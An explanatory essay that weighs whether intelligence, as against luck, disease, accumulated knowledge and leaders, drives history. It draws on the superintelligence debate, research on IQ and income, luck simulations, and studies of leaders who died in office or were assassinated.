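# Could advanced intelligence be the main driver of history, given luck, disease, environment and tinkering?

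## What does it mean to say that intelligence drives history?

To say that intelligence drives history means that the ability to learn, reason and solve problems does more than anything else to determine which people, countries or species get their way. Some historians instead give first place to luck, others to disease, or to climate and geography. Many economists and anthropologists would sooner credit knowledge that builds up over generations, much of it found by tinkering, which means trying variations on a thing and keeping what works without a theory of why it works. The question has recently become practical, since anyone who expects computers to outthink humans would want to know how much difference that would make.

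### The argument from other animals

The usual case for intelligence starts with other species, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument on the Oxford Martin School's page for his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Many animals are stronger or better armed than humans, but humans dominate them because human brains are cleverer. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Bostrom argues that if machines one day surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on the machines in the same way. He calls such a machine a superintelligence, meaning a mind or system of minds much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

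Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about such machines for two decades, tells the same story as natural history in *The Power of Intelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Predators and prey spent ages evolving in response to each other. When one species grew a shell, another evolved to crack it, and when one became poisonous, another evolved to tolerate the poison. No species won this contest until humans, who had no armour, appeared.

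Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this gets the source of human success wrong. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as final.) Intellect helps, she writes, but humans are powerful largely because they share and save up their small discoveries. Without that inheritance, she reckons, a human mind achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Alice is smarter, so Bob owes his advantage to the intelligence of everyone who lived between them, and also to better coordination. The height of organisation for Alice might be an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks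 and instant messages.

The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams argues in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that no individual, however clever, could design even a kayak from scratch.

Bostrom doesn't deny any of this. Thought Economics quotes him as saying that human brains are responsible for the accumulation of technical and scientific advances and for complex social organisation. Oxford University Press likewise credits bulldozers and knives to the brains that invented them in its summary of his book. Both sides therefore agree that knowledge accumulates, but they disagree about what deserves the credit. Stating that disagreement properly, and settling it, takes some care with words.

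### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is and answering that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. He was then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that his definition implied this, and added that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

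If the only way to tell who is intelligent is to see who got their way, then the most intelligent always win. The claim that intelligence drives history becomes true by definition, and no battle, plague or election could count against it.

The definition that caused trouble for Patel is a respectable one. The blog post *There is a fundamental link between prediction and intelligence* (atelfo, 2023) quotes a near-identical version, well known to AI researchers, as the ability of an agent (anything that acts) "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Stalin objection may be a little hasty, because Stalin got his way in one environment, from one office. Under this definition, his intelligence also depends on how he would have done in thousands of other environments, most of them without a secret police to help him.

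Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take a similar line in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence by what it does, which is to predict what will happen and steer events towards a chosen end. Their example of steering is Stockfish, a chess program that drives the game towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. Chess is an easy case because both players start with the same pieces, so the result shows something about the players. The sides in history seldom start out so equal. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no problem with other definitions in other contexts, and a different one works better for history.

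From here on, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. This is close to the other definition atelfo quotes, a general mental capability that includes planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. The definition is useful here because an observer can estimate intelligence before knowing who won. Power means the ability to get one's way, whether it comes from office, money, weapons, allies or the trust of strangers. Patel ends up separating the two as well. He writes that Trump is powerful because a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate gives him authority, and that "the physicists are not running the world".

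Grace's argument also depends on distinguishing individual intelligence from accumulated knowledge. Individual intelligence is the ability of one mind, apart from the knowledge, tools and allies it inherits. Accumulated knowledge is the stock of skills, tools and institutions that generations have built up and passed on by teaching and copying. Some writers would object to this distinction. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that it belongs to a person together with a context, which may include language, technology and other people, and that performance generally changes when the context does. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful*, calls humanity an "anthology intelligence", a collective mind built by knowledge compounding across generations. These writers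 may well be right about performance. But if we count accumulated knowledge as part of intelligence, we can no longer ask which of the two did more, and that is what Grace and Bostrom disagree about.

"Power" is also ambiguous, since it can mean power over nature or power over people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use the word for the ability to modify one's environment. By that measure, they say, modern humans are in a sense superintelligent compared with their pre-technological ancestors, though the two differ little in biology. Bob commands far more of nature than Alice did, but he probably has no more say over his neighbours than she had over hers, and possibly less. Stalin's power was mostly over people. Everybody's command of nature can grow at once, but when one person gains power over others, somebody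 else usually loses out, so Bob's command of nature doesn't settle much about who gains power over other people. Grace concedes that the debate uses "power" and "control" vaguely.

### What makes something the main driver

Every house fire needs oxygen, but the houses that didn't burn had just as much of it, so oxygen explains almost none of the difference between them and the houses that did. To explain that difference, an investigator looks at wiring, stoves and cigarettes. If no house in town has sprinklers, they can't explain any of the difference either, and a fire doesn't need them, yet installing them would change how many houses burn down.

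A main driver is the factor that does most to determine an outcome. "Does most" can mean that the factor explains differences in outcomes, that changing it changes the outcome, or that the outcome wouldn't happen without it. How well a factor explains differences may not show what would happen if it changed, and vice versa. For example, fires that draw more fire engines tend to do more damage, so the number of engines explains much of the difference in damage, but sending fewer engines would increase the damage.

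The readers who argued under Patel's post moved between these meanings without saying so. The point that physicists don't run the world is about differences, since skill at abstract reasoning isn't mainly what separates presidents from other people. One reader asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten more points of IQ (the score on an intelligence test, where 100 is average). This question is about changing results. Another reader thought he would do worse, because televised politics rewards instinct. The first reader also asked whether someone with an IQ of 70, lower than roughly 98 people in 100, could become president. If the answer is no, some minimum of intelligence is indispensable to the job, but intelligence might still explain almost nothing about which of a hundred plausible candidates gets it.

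The two sides of the quarrel over Alice and Bob are making different kinds of claim. The comparison between Alice and Bob is about differences between eras, and accumulated knowledge is a very strong candidate to explain those, because brains changed little while the stock of knowledge grew enormously. Bostrom's claim is closer to one about what was indispensable. A chimpanzee in Bob's apartment, with the same bank account and internet connection, would get very little out of them. Both claims can be right, just as fire needs both fuel and oxygen and nobody can say which contributed more. The machine debate depends on the remaining meaning, which is how much results would change if intelligence rose well beyond its present level, and neither example addresses that directly.

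### Correlation and the share of variation explained

Claims about differences usually come with a number, such as a correlation or the share of variation explained. If a table lists a thousand people's scores on a reasoning test alongside their incomes, the correlation is a figure between −1 and 1 for how closely the two columns move together. It is 1 if income rises in perfect step with the score, 0 if income shows no tendency to rise or fall with it, and −1 if income falls in perfect step as the score rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, which is the fraction of the differences in income that goes with differences in score. A correlation of 0.3 gives 9 percent, 0.5 gives 25 percent, and about 0.7 gives half.

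Nine percent of the variance matters more than it sounds. If scores and incomes both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score will also have the higher income about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With a correlation of 0.5, it happens about 67 times. That edge would matter a great deal over a thousand bets, but it would be little help in predicting how one person's life will turn out.

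The share also depends on how much the factor varies within the group, which is easy to forget. Suppose that

outcome = b × intelligence + everything else,

and that "everything else" has no connection with intelligence. Then

share explained = b²s² / (b²s² + e²),

where s is the spread (the standard deviation) of intelligence in the group and e is the spread of everything else. Let b be 1 and e be 3. In a group where s is 1, intelligence explains 1/(1 + 9), a tenth of the variation. Where s is 9, it explains 81/(81 + 9), nine tenths. One extra unit of intelligence does exactly the same work in both groups. Among people of identical intelligence the share would be zero, just as it is for oxygen among houses.

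One of Patel's readers objected that humans are all very similar in intelligence, so their dependence on one another may not carry over to a superintelligence. Grace had anticipated the point about similarity and doubts that the human range is so narrow.

### One person, a society, a species

The question can also have different answers at different scales. For individuals, the question is whether more intelligent people do better than their contemporaries. Studies of test scores and income are relevant here, as is Grace's remark that today's geniuses live much like people of average intelligence today. Because contemporaries can draw on much the same accumulated knowledge, comparing them is a fairly clean test of individual intelligence, though family money and schooling can also affect the results.

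The answer may be quite different for a society. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, says that individual IQ correlates only modestly with individual income, while national IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes. He attributes the difference to spillover, because smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. The national correlation probably arises partly because wealth raises test scores, since rich countries have better schools, food and medicine, all of which can improve scores. Other evidence about societies doesn't depend on national test averages. It includes what happened when a leader died by accident, which armies an epidemic destroyed, how harvests followed the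 climate, and how engines came to be built.

Only one species has built cities, so we can't compare many cases statistically. The evidence has to come from comparisons with other animals and from experiments in which people pass a skill down a line of learners. Researchers also disagree about what set humans apart. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), maintains that human capacities for culture are a specialised product of natural selection, not just a by-product of intelligence, which favours Grace's view. (She names what appears to be his book as the standard reference for her view, but admits she hasn't read it.) In a study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that humans were set apart by a larger general capacity for handling information,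 rather than by any single trait such as social reasoning. That sounds much closer to Bostrom's view.

Findings at one scale don't automatically apply at another. Trevithick's talent did far more for his country than for him. A trait can also help an individual without helping the group. One that helps a candidate win the presidency won't create a second presidency if everybody acquires it. Grace thinks the argument from gorillas has this kind of flaw, since it moves from what humanity did to other species to what one machine could do to humanity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, a famously quick mathematician, "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She says anyone who expects a single mind somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons is off by a factor of about a hundred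 thousand.

A machine may not count as a single mind for this purpose, though. One of Patel's readers pointed out that an AI which can copy itself and transfer its memories is already a collective. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks machines that rely on processing power alone are unlikely to outcompete humans intellectually, but he sees nothing to stop machines from having a culture of their own. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with one another.

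## How much does intelligence change the course of one life?

Children who do well on intelligence tests tend to have more schooling, better jobs and somewhat more money as adults than children who do badly. Almost all researchers who study the matter accept this, but they disagree about how strong the tendency is and whether intelligence causes it.

### Schooling, jobs and pay

Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, pooled the studies that tested people's intelligence and later recorded how they fared. His analysis, first published in 2007, covers only Western countries, and nearly three quarters of its data sets on intelligence come from the United States. The figures below come from the studies he considers best, in which people took the test before age 19 and researchers recorded their success after age 29. The last column gives the correlation between success and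 an index of the parents' social and economic status.

| Outcome | People tested | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variation explained | Correlation with parents' status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 26,504 | 0.56 | 31% | 0.55 |
| Occupation | 43,304 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.38 |
| Income | 29,152 | 0.23 | 5% | 0.18 |

Intelligence is a good predictor of how long people stay in education but a rather poor predictor of what they earn. Parents' status is no better a predictor. Strenze concludes that financial success is hard to predict from anything.

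He also lists correlations that other researchers have pooled, including some with outcomes that reflect getting one's way more directly than income does. Intelligence correlates at 0.53 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.10 with popularity in a group, and 0.07 with success in negotiation. The negotiation figure rests on five studies with 862 people, so it could easily be inaccurate. Still, intelligence seems to help people do their jobs more than it helps them negotiate.

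Correcting for measurement error strengthens the correlation between intelligence and income only slightly. People have bad days when they take tests, and they misremember their incomes, which can make the correlation look weaker than it is. Strenze corrected for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the correlation between people's first answers and their repeat answers. With a typical reliability of 0.83 for both test scores and reported income, the average correlation of 0.19 becomes 0.19/0.83, or 0.23. The share of the variation in income that intelligence explains rises from a little under 4 percent to 5 percent.

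But the reliability figure for income came from asking people the same question again a few months later. That corrects for bad memory, but not for the fact that one year's pay can be a poor guide to a whole career, so the correlation with lifetime earnings is probably higher. *Can intelligence predict income*, an analysis from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, found a correlation of about 0.5 using a military aptitude test, which would mean that intelligence explains about a quarter of the variation in income. One analysis doesn't outweigh the fifteen samples behind Strenze's 0.23, but it suggests that 5 percent is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the top.

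Strenze describes three rival explanations for the link between intelligence and success. Intelligent people may simply be better at solving problems in life and work. Or prosperous, educated parents may raise both their children's test scores and their children's prospects, in which case intelligence itself has little effect. Or colleges and employers may select people by their test scores, so that a high score helps them whatever it measures. American colleges do rely on admissions tests that correlate strongly with IQ tests.

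Parents can't be the whole explanation. In most studies, intelligence still predicts success when researchers compare people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes. Family background also still matters among people with similar scores. *More than general intelligence*, a paper on ability and occupation, cites research within families as further evidence that intelligence is a cause. Siblings share parents and usually a neighbourhood, so those can't easily explain why the one with the higher score does better.

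### Where the figure for an IQ of 130 comes from

Grace argues that cognitive ability doesn't seem to be a large factor in success, partly because people with an IQ of 130 earn "very roughly" $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. That range comes from a 2007 Ohio State University press release, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds*, about work by the economist Jay Zagorsky. He used a survey that had followed 7,403 Americans since 1979, and looked at their finances in 2004, when they were about 39 to 47 years old. According to the release, each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, which comes to $6,060 to $18,480 for 30 points.

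*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) puts the lower figure at $234, so the range should start at about $7,000. A more serious problem is that these estimates hold several other traits constant. If schooling is one of them, the estimates leave out whatever a clever child gains by staying in school longer, which could be a lot. In the Institute for Family Studies analysis, nearly half of the connection between test scores and income ran through education.

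The upper figure of $18,500 was around two fifths of the median American household income in 2004, which was about $44,000. Grace's range is too wide to show that intelligence matters little for income, because the effect could be anything from a minor perk to a different standard of living.

Her case is stronger for wealth. Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and total wealth, and Scientific American reports that people in his data with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than those with an IQ of 110. Among people who scored above 125, 6 percent had maxed out a credit card and 11 percent occasionally missed payments. He suspected that high scorers save less, though his data couldn't show why. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) adds that each further year of education, beyond a certain point, was associated with more than $2,200 in net worth, and divorce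 with a loss of over $28,000. The release describes a comparison between people "in similar circumstances", and intelligence may have helped put them in those circumstances, so the same caution applies here.

### A correlation of 0.3 worked through

Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a caption in a psychology textbook, gives the correlation between test score and income in Zagorsky's data as 0.3, which is a reasonable middle value to experiment with. Suppose ability and some outcome, such as career success, both follow a bell curve and have that correlation. Ability then explains 9 percent of the variation in the outcome.

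Take someone two standard deviations above average in ability, which means an IQ of 130. Their expected outcome is

0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average.

Their actual outcome will scatter around that value with a spread of

√(1 − 0.3²) = √0.91 ≈ 0.95.

This person has about a 74 percent chance of ending up above average, since that happens unless they fall more than 0.6/0.95 = 0.63 spreads below expectation. To reach the top 1 percent, they need an outcome of 2.33, which is (2.33 − 0.6)/0.95 = 1.82 spreads above expectation and has about a 3.5 percent chance.

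Someone of exactly average ability has about a 0.7 percent chance of reaching the top 1 percent. The gifted person is nearly five times as likely to get there but still has a 96 percent chance of falling short.

In a city of 100,000 people, about 2,300 have an IQ above 130, and 1,000 are in the top 1 percent for success. If IQ and success were unrelated, about 23 people would be in both groups. If the correlation between IQ and success were 0.3, about 105 would be. People with an IQ above 130 would then be more than four times as common among the most successful 1 percent as in the whole city. But about 90 percent of those successful people would have an IQ below 130, and their average IQ would be about 112.

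So intelligence can have a modest effect on success in a city and still be plainly visible among its successful people. Grace's remark that elected representatives are smarter on average, but by "a slightly shifted curve", fits this pattern. A small shift in the average of a bell curve makes a large proportional difference to the number of people in its tail.

### The people at the top

Sweden has unusually good evidence on how intelligence relates to success, because for decades its armed forces tested nearly every young man. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 men's scores with their later earnings. Average ability rose with wages through most of the range, but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below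 them. Linköping University (2023) reports that ability also didn't account for the differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament.

The plateau is about as high as expected. One standard deviation above the mean is an IQ of about 115, a little more than the 112 that the worked example gives for the top 1 percent. But its flatness is strange, because with a steady correlation of 0.3, average IQ should keep climbing, from about 106 at the 90th percentile of income to about 110 at the 99th.

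In Finland, average test scores do keep rising among the highest earners. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the exercise with data on more than 300,000 Finnish conscripts. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar for the lower nine tenths of earners, but after that the Finnish curve gets steeper. Men in the top 1 percent of earners had scored, on average, at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentile points above men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

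Terviö can't explain the difference. Perhaps the two countries separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter mostly for the rich. Or perhaps some future high earners in Sweden didn't make an effort on the test, which young men there took before military service. Until someone finds the reason, the plateau in Swedish men's wages is a shaky basis for any general law. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the Swedish researchers themselves want studies of other countries and other kinds of ability.

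Even a real plateau wouldn't show that extra ability stops being useful. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able men were at each level of earnings. To learn whether ability pays, we need to know average earnings at each level of ability. Terviö looked at this and found that average earnings rose across the whole range of ability, slightly faster at the top.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s, supports the same conclusion. Its researchers gave 13-year-olds a university entrance exam, because an ordinary test would not have separated the most able from one another, and then followed them for decades. Among children in the top 1 percent, those in the highest quarter later earned more doctorates and registered more patents than those in the lowest quarter. Studies of narrow groups can also understate the effect of ability,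 since it explains little among people whom an employer or university has already selected for it. Strenze excluded such samples for that reason.

Politicians and chief executives make decisions that others have to live with. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) examined every municipal politician and national legislator in Sweden. They found that politicians were more able than the population they came from, even when compared with people from the same family background. The politicians also came from all social classes in remarkably even proportions, so the result doesn't just reflect a clever upper class running the country.

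*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, 2018) used results from the same military tests for about a million Swedish men. Chief executives of large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors. On a combination of cognitive ability, traits such as emotional stability, and height, the typical large-company chief executive was in the top 5 percent of the population. Male managers who had a better combination than this but never ran a large company outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. There are very few such jobs, and ability at this level makes people plausible candidates but does little to determine which of them is chosen.

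### How luck can outrun talent

Other factors must determine which of those able managers get ahead. Connections and ambition presumably matter, but researchers have also tried to estimate how much of an effect luck alone could have.

Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which simulated people go through a series of trials. Skill raises the chance of success, but so does earlier success, much as a first good job leads to a second. The most skilled people are scarce, and they gain little from this boost because they were going to succeed anyway. People of middling skill are plentiful, and a few of them have an early run of luck that carries them to the top. As a result, the most successful people are less skilled, on average, than those who are slightly less successful. Keuschnigg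 and colleagues found this pattern in Sweden, but Terviö did not find it in Finland.

A better-known simulation makes luck look almost all-powerful. In *Talent versus Luck*, Alessandro Pluchino, Alessio Biondo and Andrea Rapisarda (2018) gave 1,000 simulated people a talent between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone started with 10 units of capital. Lucky and unlucky events moved around at random for a simulated 40 years. An unlucky event halved the capital of anyone it hit. A lucky event doubled it, but only with a probability equal to the person's talent. In one run, the richest person finished with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit.

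The rules largely guarantee this. Suppose a person meets about five lucky and five unlucky events in a career. Someone of average talent turns three of the five lucky events into doublings, and someone two standard deviations more talented, at 0.8, turns four. But the number of events people meet varies enough to spread their results by nearly three doublings in either direction. On these numbers, talent explains about 3 percent of the variation in doublings.

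Talent in the simulation also doesn't help people avoid unlucky events, soften them, or look for lucky ones, which is most of what people value it for. Even someone with a talent of 1 would only break even in a typical career, because every unlucky event does its full damage. The result also depends on the number of events. If people met fifty of each kind instead of five, luck would partly cancel out while the advantage from talent kept adding up, and talent would explain about a quarter of the variation. The simulation shows that enormous inequality can arise among people of similar talent. How much real inequality arises this way depends on how often people get another chance and whether they can do anything about misfortune, neither of which we can learn from a simulation.

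An experiment with real people gives firmer evidence. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the songs and bands, and their downloads measured how appealing each song was on its own. It randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

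The eight worlds produced different hits, so quality didn't decide everything. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th among the visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The hits were also bigger in these worlds than among the independent visitors. When the researchers made popularity more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict. A few early downloads, more or less accidental, attracted later ones.

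The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Quality probably mattered more in the experiment than it does in most careers, because a listener can judge a song in three minutes and no employer can judge a manager that quickly. Employers often have to rely on what earlier employers thought, as visitors in the eight worlds relied on earlier visitors.

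### What inventors earn and what society gains

The evidence so far measures what intelligence does for the person who has it, which is the right way to judge who gets ahead but a poor guide to who changes the world. Trevithick, the steam engineer in Patel's example, was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave, and a study of test scores and income would count him as a clever man who failed. James Watt, who had a patent and a businesslike partner, died rich from an earlier kind of steam engine. We can learn very little from either man's earnings about how much his work was worth to everyone else.

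The gap between inventors' incomes and their influence is usually large. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States after the Second World War kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better goods. If something similar is true of individual inventors, their incomes reflect almost none of their influence.

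Intelligence also matters more for becoming an inventor than for becoming rich. Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which about 7 percent of the Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning later became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. That difference is steeper than any in the figures on pay. Inventing doesn't give people power over others, and Trevithick evidently had very little. Still, the difference means that a small correlation between intelligence and income is compatible with a large effect of intelligence on how everybody lives.

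### The dispute over national averages

Garett Jones, whose work Patel draws on, argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average IQ matters far more to its citizens' prosperity than their own IQs do, because everyone gains from having competent neighbours.

A stronger correlation between ability and income among countries than among individuals doesn't show that people's ability raises other people's incomes, because averaging cancels out individual luck. Suppose each person's income depends only on their own ability and independent luck, and that ability and income have a correlation of 0.3. Among groups of 10,000 people whose average abilities differ by about half a standard deviation, the correlation between average ability and average income will be almost 1, even though each point of ability still adds the same amount to a person's income.

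Jones's case therefore rests on the size of the income gaps. A one-point difference between two countries' average test scores goes with a percentage gap in income several times as large as the one that goes with a one-point difference between two people in the same country. Spillovers would produce this pattern, but so would schools, clean water and good government, if they raise both incomes and test scores.

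The data are a problem too. Much of the research uses a compilation by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. They often relied on small or unrepresentative samples and filled in some countries by averaging their neighbours. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010), in *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans*, applied explicit rules for including studies and arrived at about 82 by British standards. They also doubted that Western tests measure the same thing in people who have had little Western schooling. An estimate that can move by twelve points when researchers choose samples more carefully is a weak basis for comparing countries. Jones can answer that international school tests, which use better samples, rank countries in a similar way, but a school test is even more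 likely to reflect the quality of the schools.

Average IQ scores also rose by roughly three points a decade in many rich countries during the twentieth century, a trend named after the political scientist James Flynn. Genes can't have changed that fast, so living conditions, which improve with wealth, must be able to change a national average substantially. Jones accepts that averages can change and sees this as a reason to improve nutrition and schooling. Wealth and scores probably each raise the other, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

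Strenze suggests that countries may also differ in how well they use the ability they have. A society that gives demanding jobs to able people, whoever their parents are, should grow faster than one with the same test scores that reserves those jobs for the well connected. In that case, a nation's average score would matter less than whether people as able as Trevithick get to work on engines.

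## Do leaders and accidents change the course of nations?

Test scores poorly predict which of many able people gets a top job. But whoever gets it may make decisions for millions, so one person, or an accident that befalls one person, could change a nation's history. Nineteenth-century writers argued fiercely over whether this happens but had no way to test it. Economists have since tested it by comparing countries before and after their leaders died suddenly.

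### The quarrel over great men

In his lectures on heroes, published in 1841, the Scottish historian Thomas Carlyle took the extreme view that the "history of the world is but the biography of great men".

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer replied in *The Study of Sociology* (1873) that Carlyle had stopped explaining too early, because great men have causes too. "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him," he wrote. Spencer asked what chance James Watt would have had of building a steam engine in a tribe that knew nothing of iron. Grace makes much the same point with Alice, her Stone Age genius.

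Leo Tolstoy went further in *War and Peace* (1869) by denying that leaders steer events at all. He wrote that a king is history's slave. In his account of the battle of Borodino, Napoleon's troops carried out none of his orders and fought the battle anyway. Some historians had blamed a cold for Napoleon's failure to win outright. Tolstoy replied that this would make the valet who forgot Napoleon's waterproof boots the saviour of Russia, which he thought absurd.

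The American psychologist William James thought small accidents could plausibly change a nation's course. In *Great Men, Great Thoughts, and the Environment* (1880), he asked whether Britain would have had its imperial ambitions if Robert Clive, who later conquered Bengal, had succeeded in shooting himself as a young man in Madras. James answered Spencer with an argument borrowed from Darwin. He said that unusual people, like variations among animals, appear for reasons unrelated to what their society needs, and that society then takes them up or ignores them. A genius may therefore be born in the wrong century and have no influence, or never appear when society is ready for one.

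Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, thought a substitute would always appear. Without Napoleon, he wrote, "another would have filled his place". This claim is the easiest part of the dispute to test. If Engels was right, a leader's sudden death should make no lasting difference, because the substitute will do much the same things, whereas James's view implies that it should sometimes make a large one.

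### Leaders who died in office

Comparing a country before and after a change of leader doesn't always reveal the leader's effect, because the state of the country affects who leads it. American voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are less common when growth is high. If a government falls in a recession and the economy then recovers by itself, the recovery can be wrongly attributed to the new leader.

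Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by looking only at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. Among the national leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with usable growth figures. Heart disease was the most common cause, but Australia's Harold Holt drowned while skin-diving and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka fell from a horse. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after. They left out the year of the death because any turmoil then might have come from the funeral and the succession rather than the new leader's policies.

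On average, growth hardly changed after a leader's death. This could mean that leaders made no difference, or that some deaths removed good leaders and others removed bad ones. Jones and Olken therefore tested the size of the changes and ignored their direction. Growth varies from year to year, so two five-year averages will differ somewhat even under the same leader. If leaders matter, the averages before and after a death should differ by more than usual, with growth rising in some countries and falling in others.

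Let σ be the usual spread of growth from year to year, T the number of years in each average, and θ the extra annual growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. If successive leaders are no more alike than two leaders picked at random, then

variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/T + 2θ².

The first term is ordinary noise, and the second is the leaders' effect. Jones and Olken found that the variance around deaths was 1.312 times what noise alone would produce. With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5 years,

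θ = σ√(0.312/T) = 6 × √0.0624 ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year.

This is a big effect. After twenty years, a country that grows at 3.5 percent a year will be about a third richer than if it had grown at 2 percent.

The evidence that leaders make a difference is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a result this large would turn up about 6 times in 100 on one of Jones and Olken's two tests and about 2 times in 100 on the other. The results were stronger for leaders who had held office for at least two years, which makes sense, since the others had little time to do anything. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual. They also found that slow or fast growth didn't predict the deaths.

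Almost all of the effect came from autocracies. The deaths of 29 autocrats implied a θ of 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. The clearest changes followed the deaths of autocrats who ruled without political parties, though there were only nine of these.

One of Jones and Olken's examples is Samora Machel of Mozambique, who set up a one-party communist state in 1975 and nationalised all private land. Most of the Portuguese settlers fled and an insurgency began. The economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year until Machel died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, elections and peace with the insurgents, and the economy then grew by 2.4 percent a year. No legislature could stop Machel, whereas a democratic leader usually has to persuade one. Jones and Olken point out that such restraints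 can also do harm, since they might have held back Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China.

But democratic leaders may not be as powerless as the result suggests. The same voters may well choose similar leaders one after another, so a death could change little even if leaders had a great deal of influence. Either way, Engels's prediction fits democracies fairly well and dictatorships badly.

Showing that leaders matter in general is also much easier than showing which ones did. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Many leaders credited with economic genius, and some blamed for economic folly, may therefore owe their reputations to random variation in growth.

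### Assassins who missed

After Abraham Lincoln's murder in 1865, Benjamin Disraeli told the British parliament that "assassination has never changed the history of the world". This would have been hard to prove, because assassins tend to strike in times of crisis, when a country may be about to change anyway.

Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (working paper 2007, journal article 2009) avoids this problem by comparing assassinations with failed attempts. A crisis may explain why somebody fires at a president, but whether the bullet hits is largely luck. Lee Harvey Oswald hit John F. Kennedy in a moving car from 265 feet away. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed several bystanders instead.

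Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives and found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. For their main comparison, they used the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. If success was mostly luck, the countries where leaders died should have looked much like those where leaders survived. They did on seven of the eight characteristics Jones and Olken checked, including democracy, war, and the leader's age and time in office. The exception was population, and one mismatch in eight could easily be chance.

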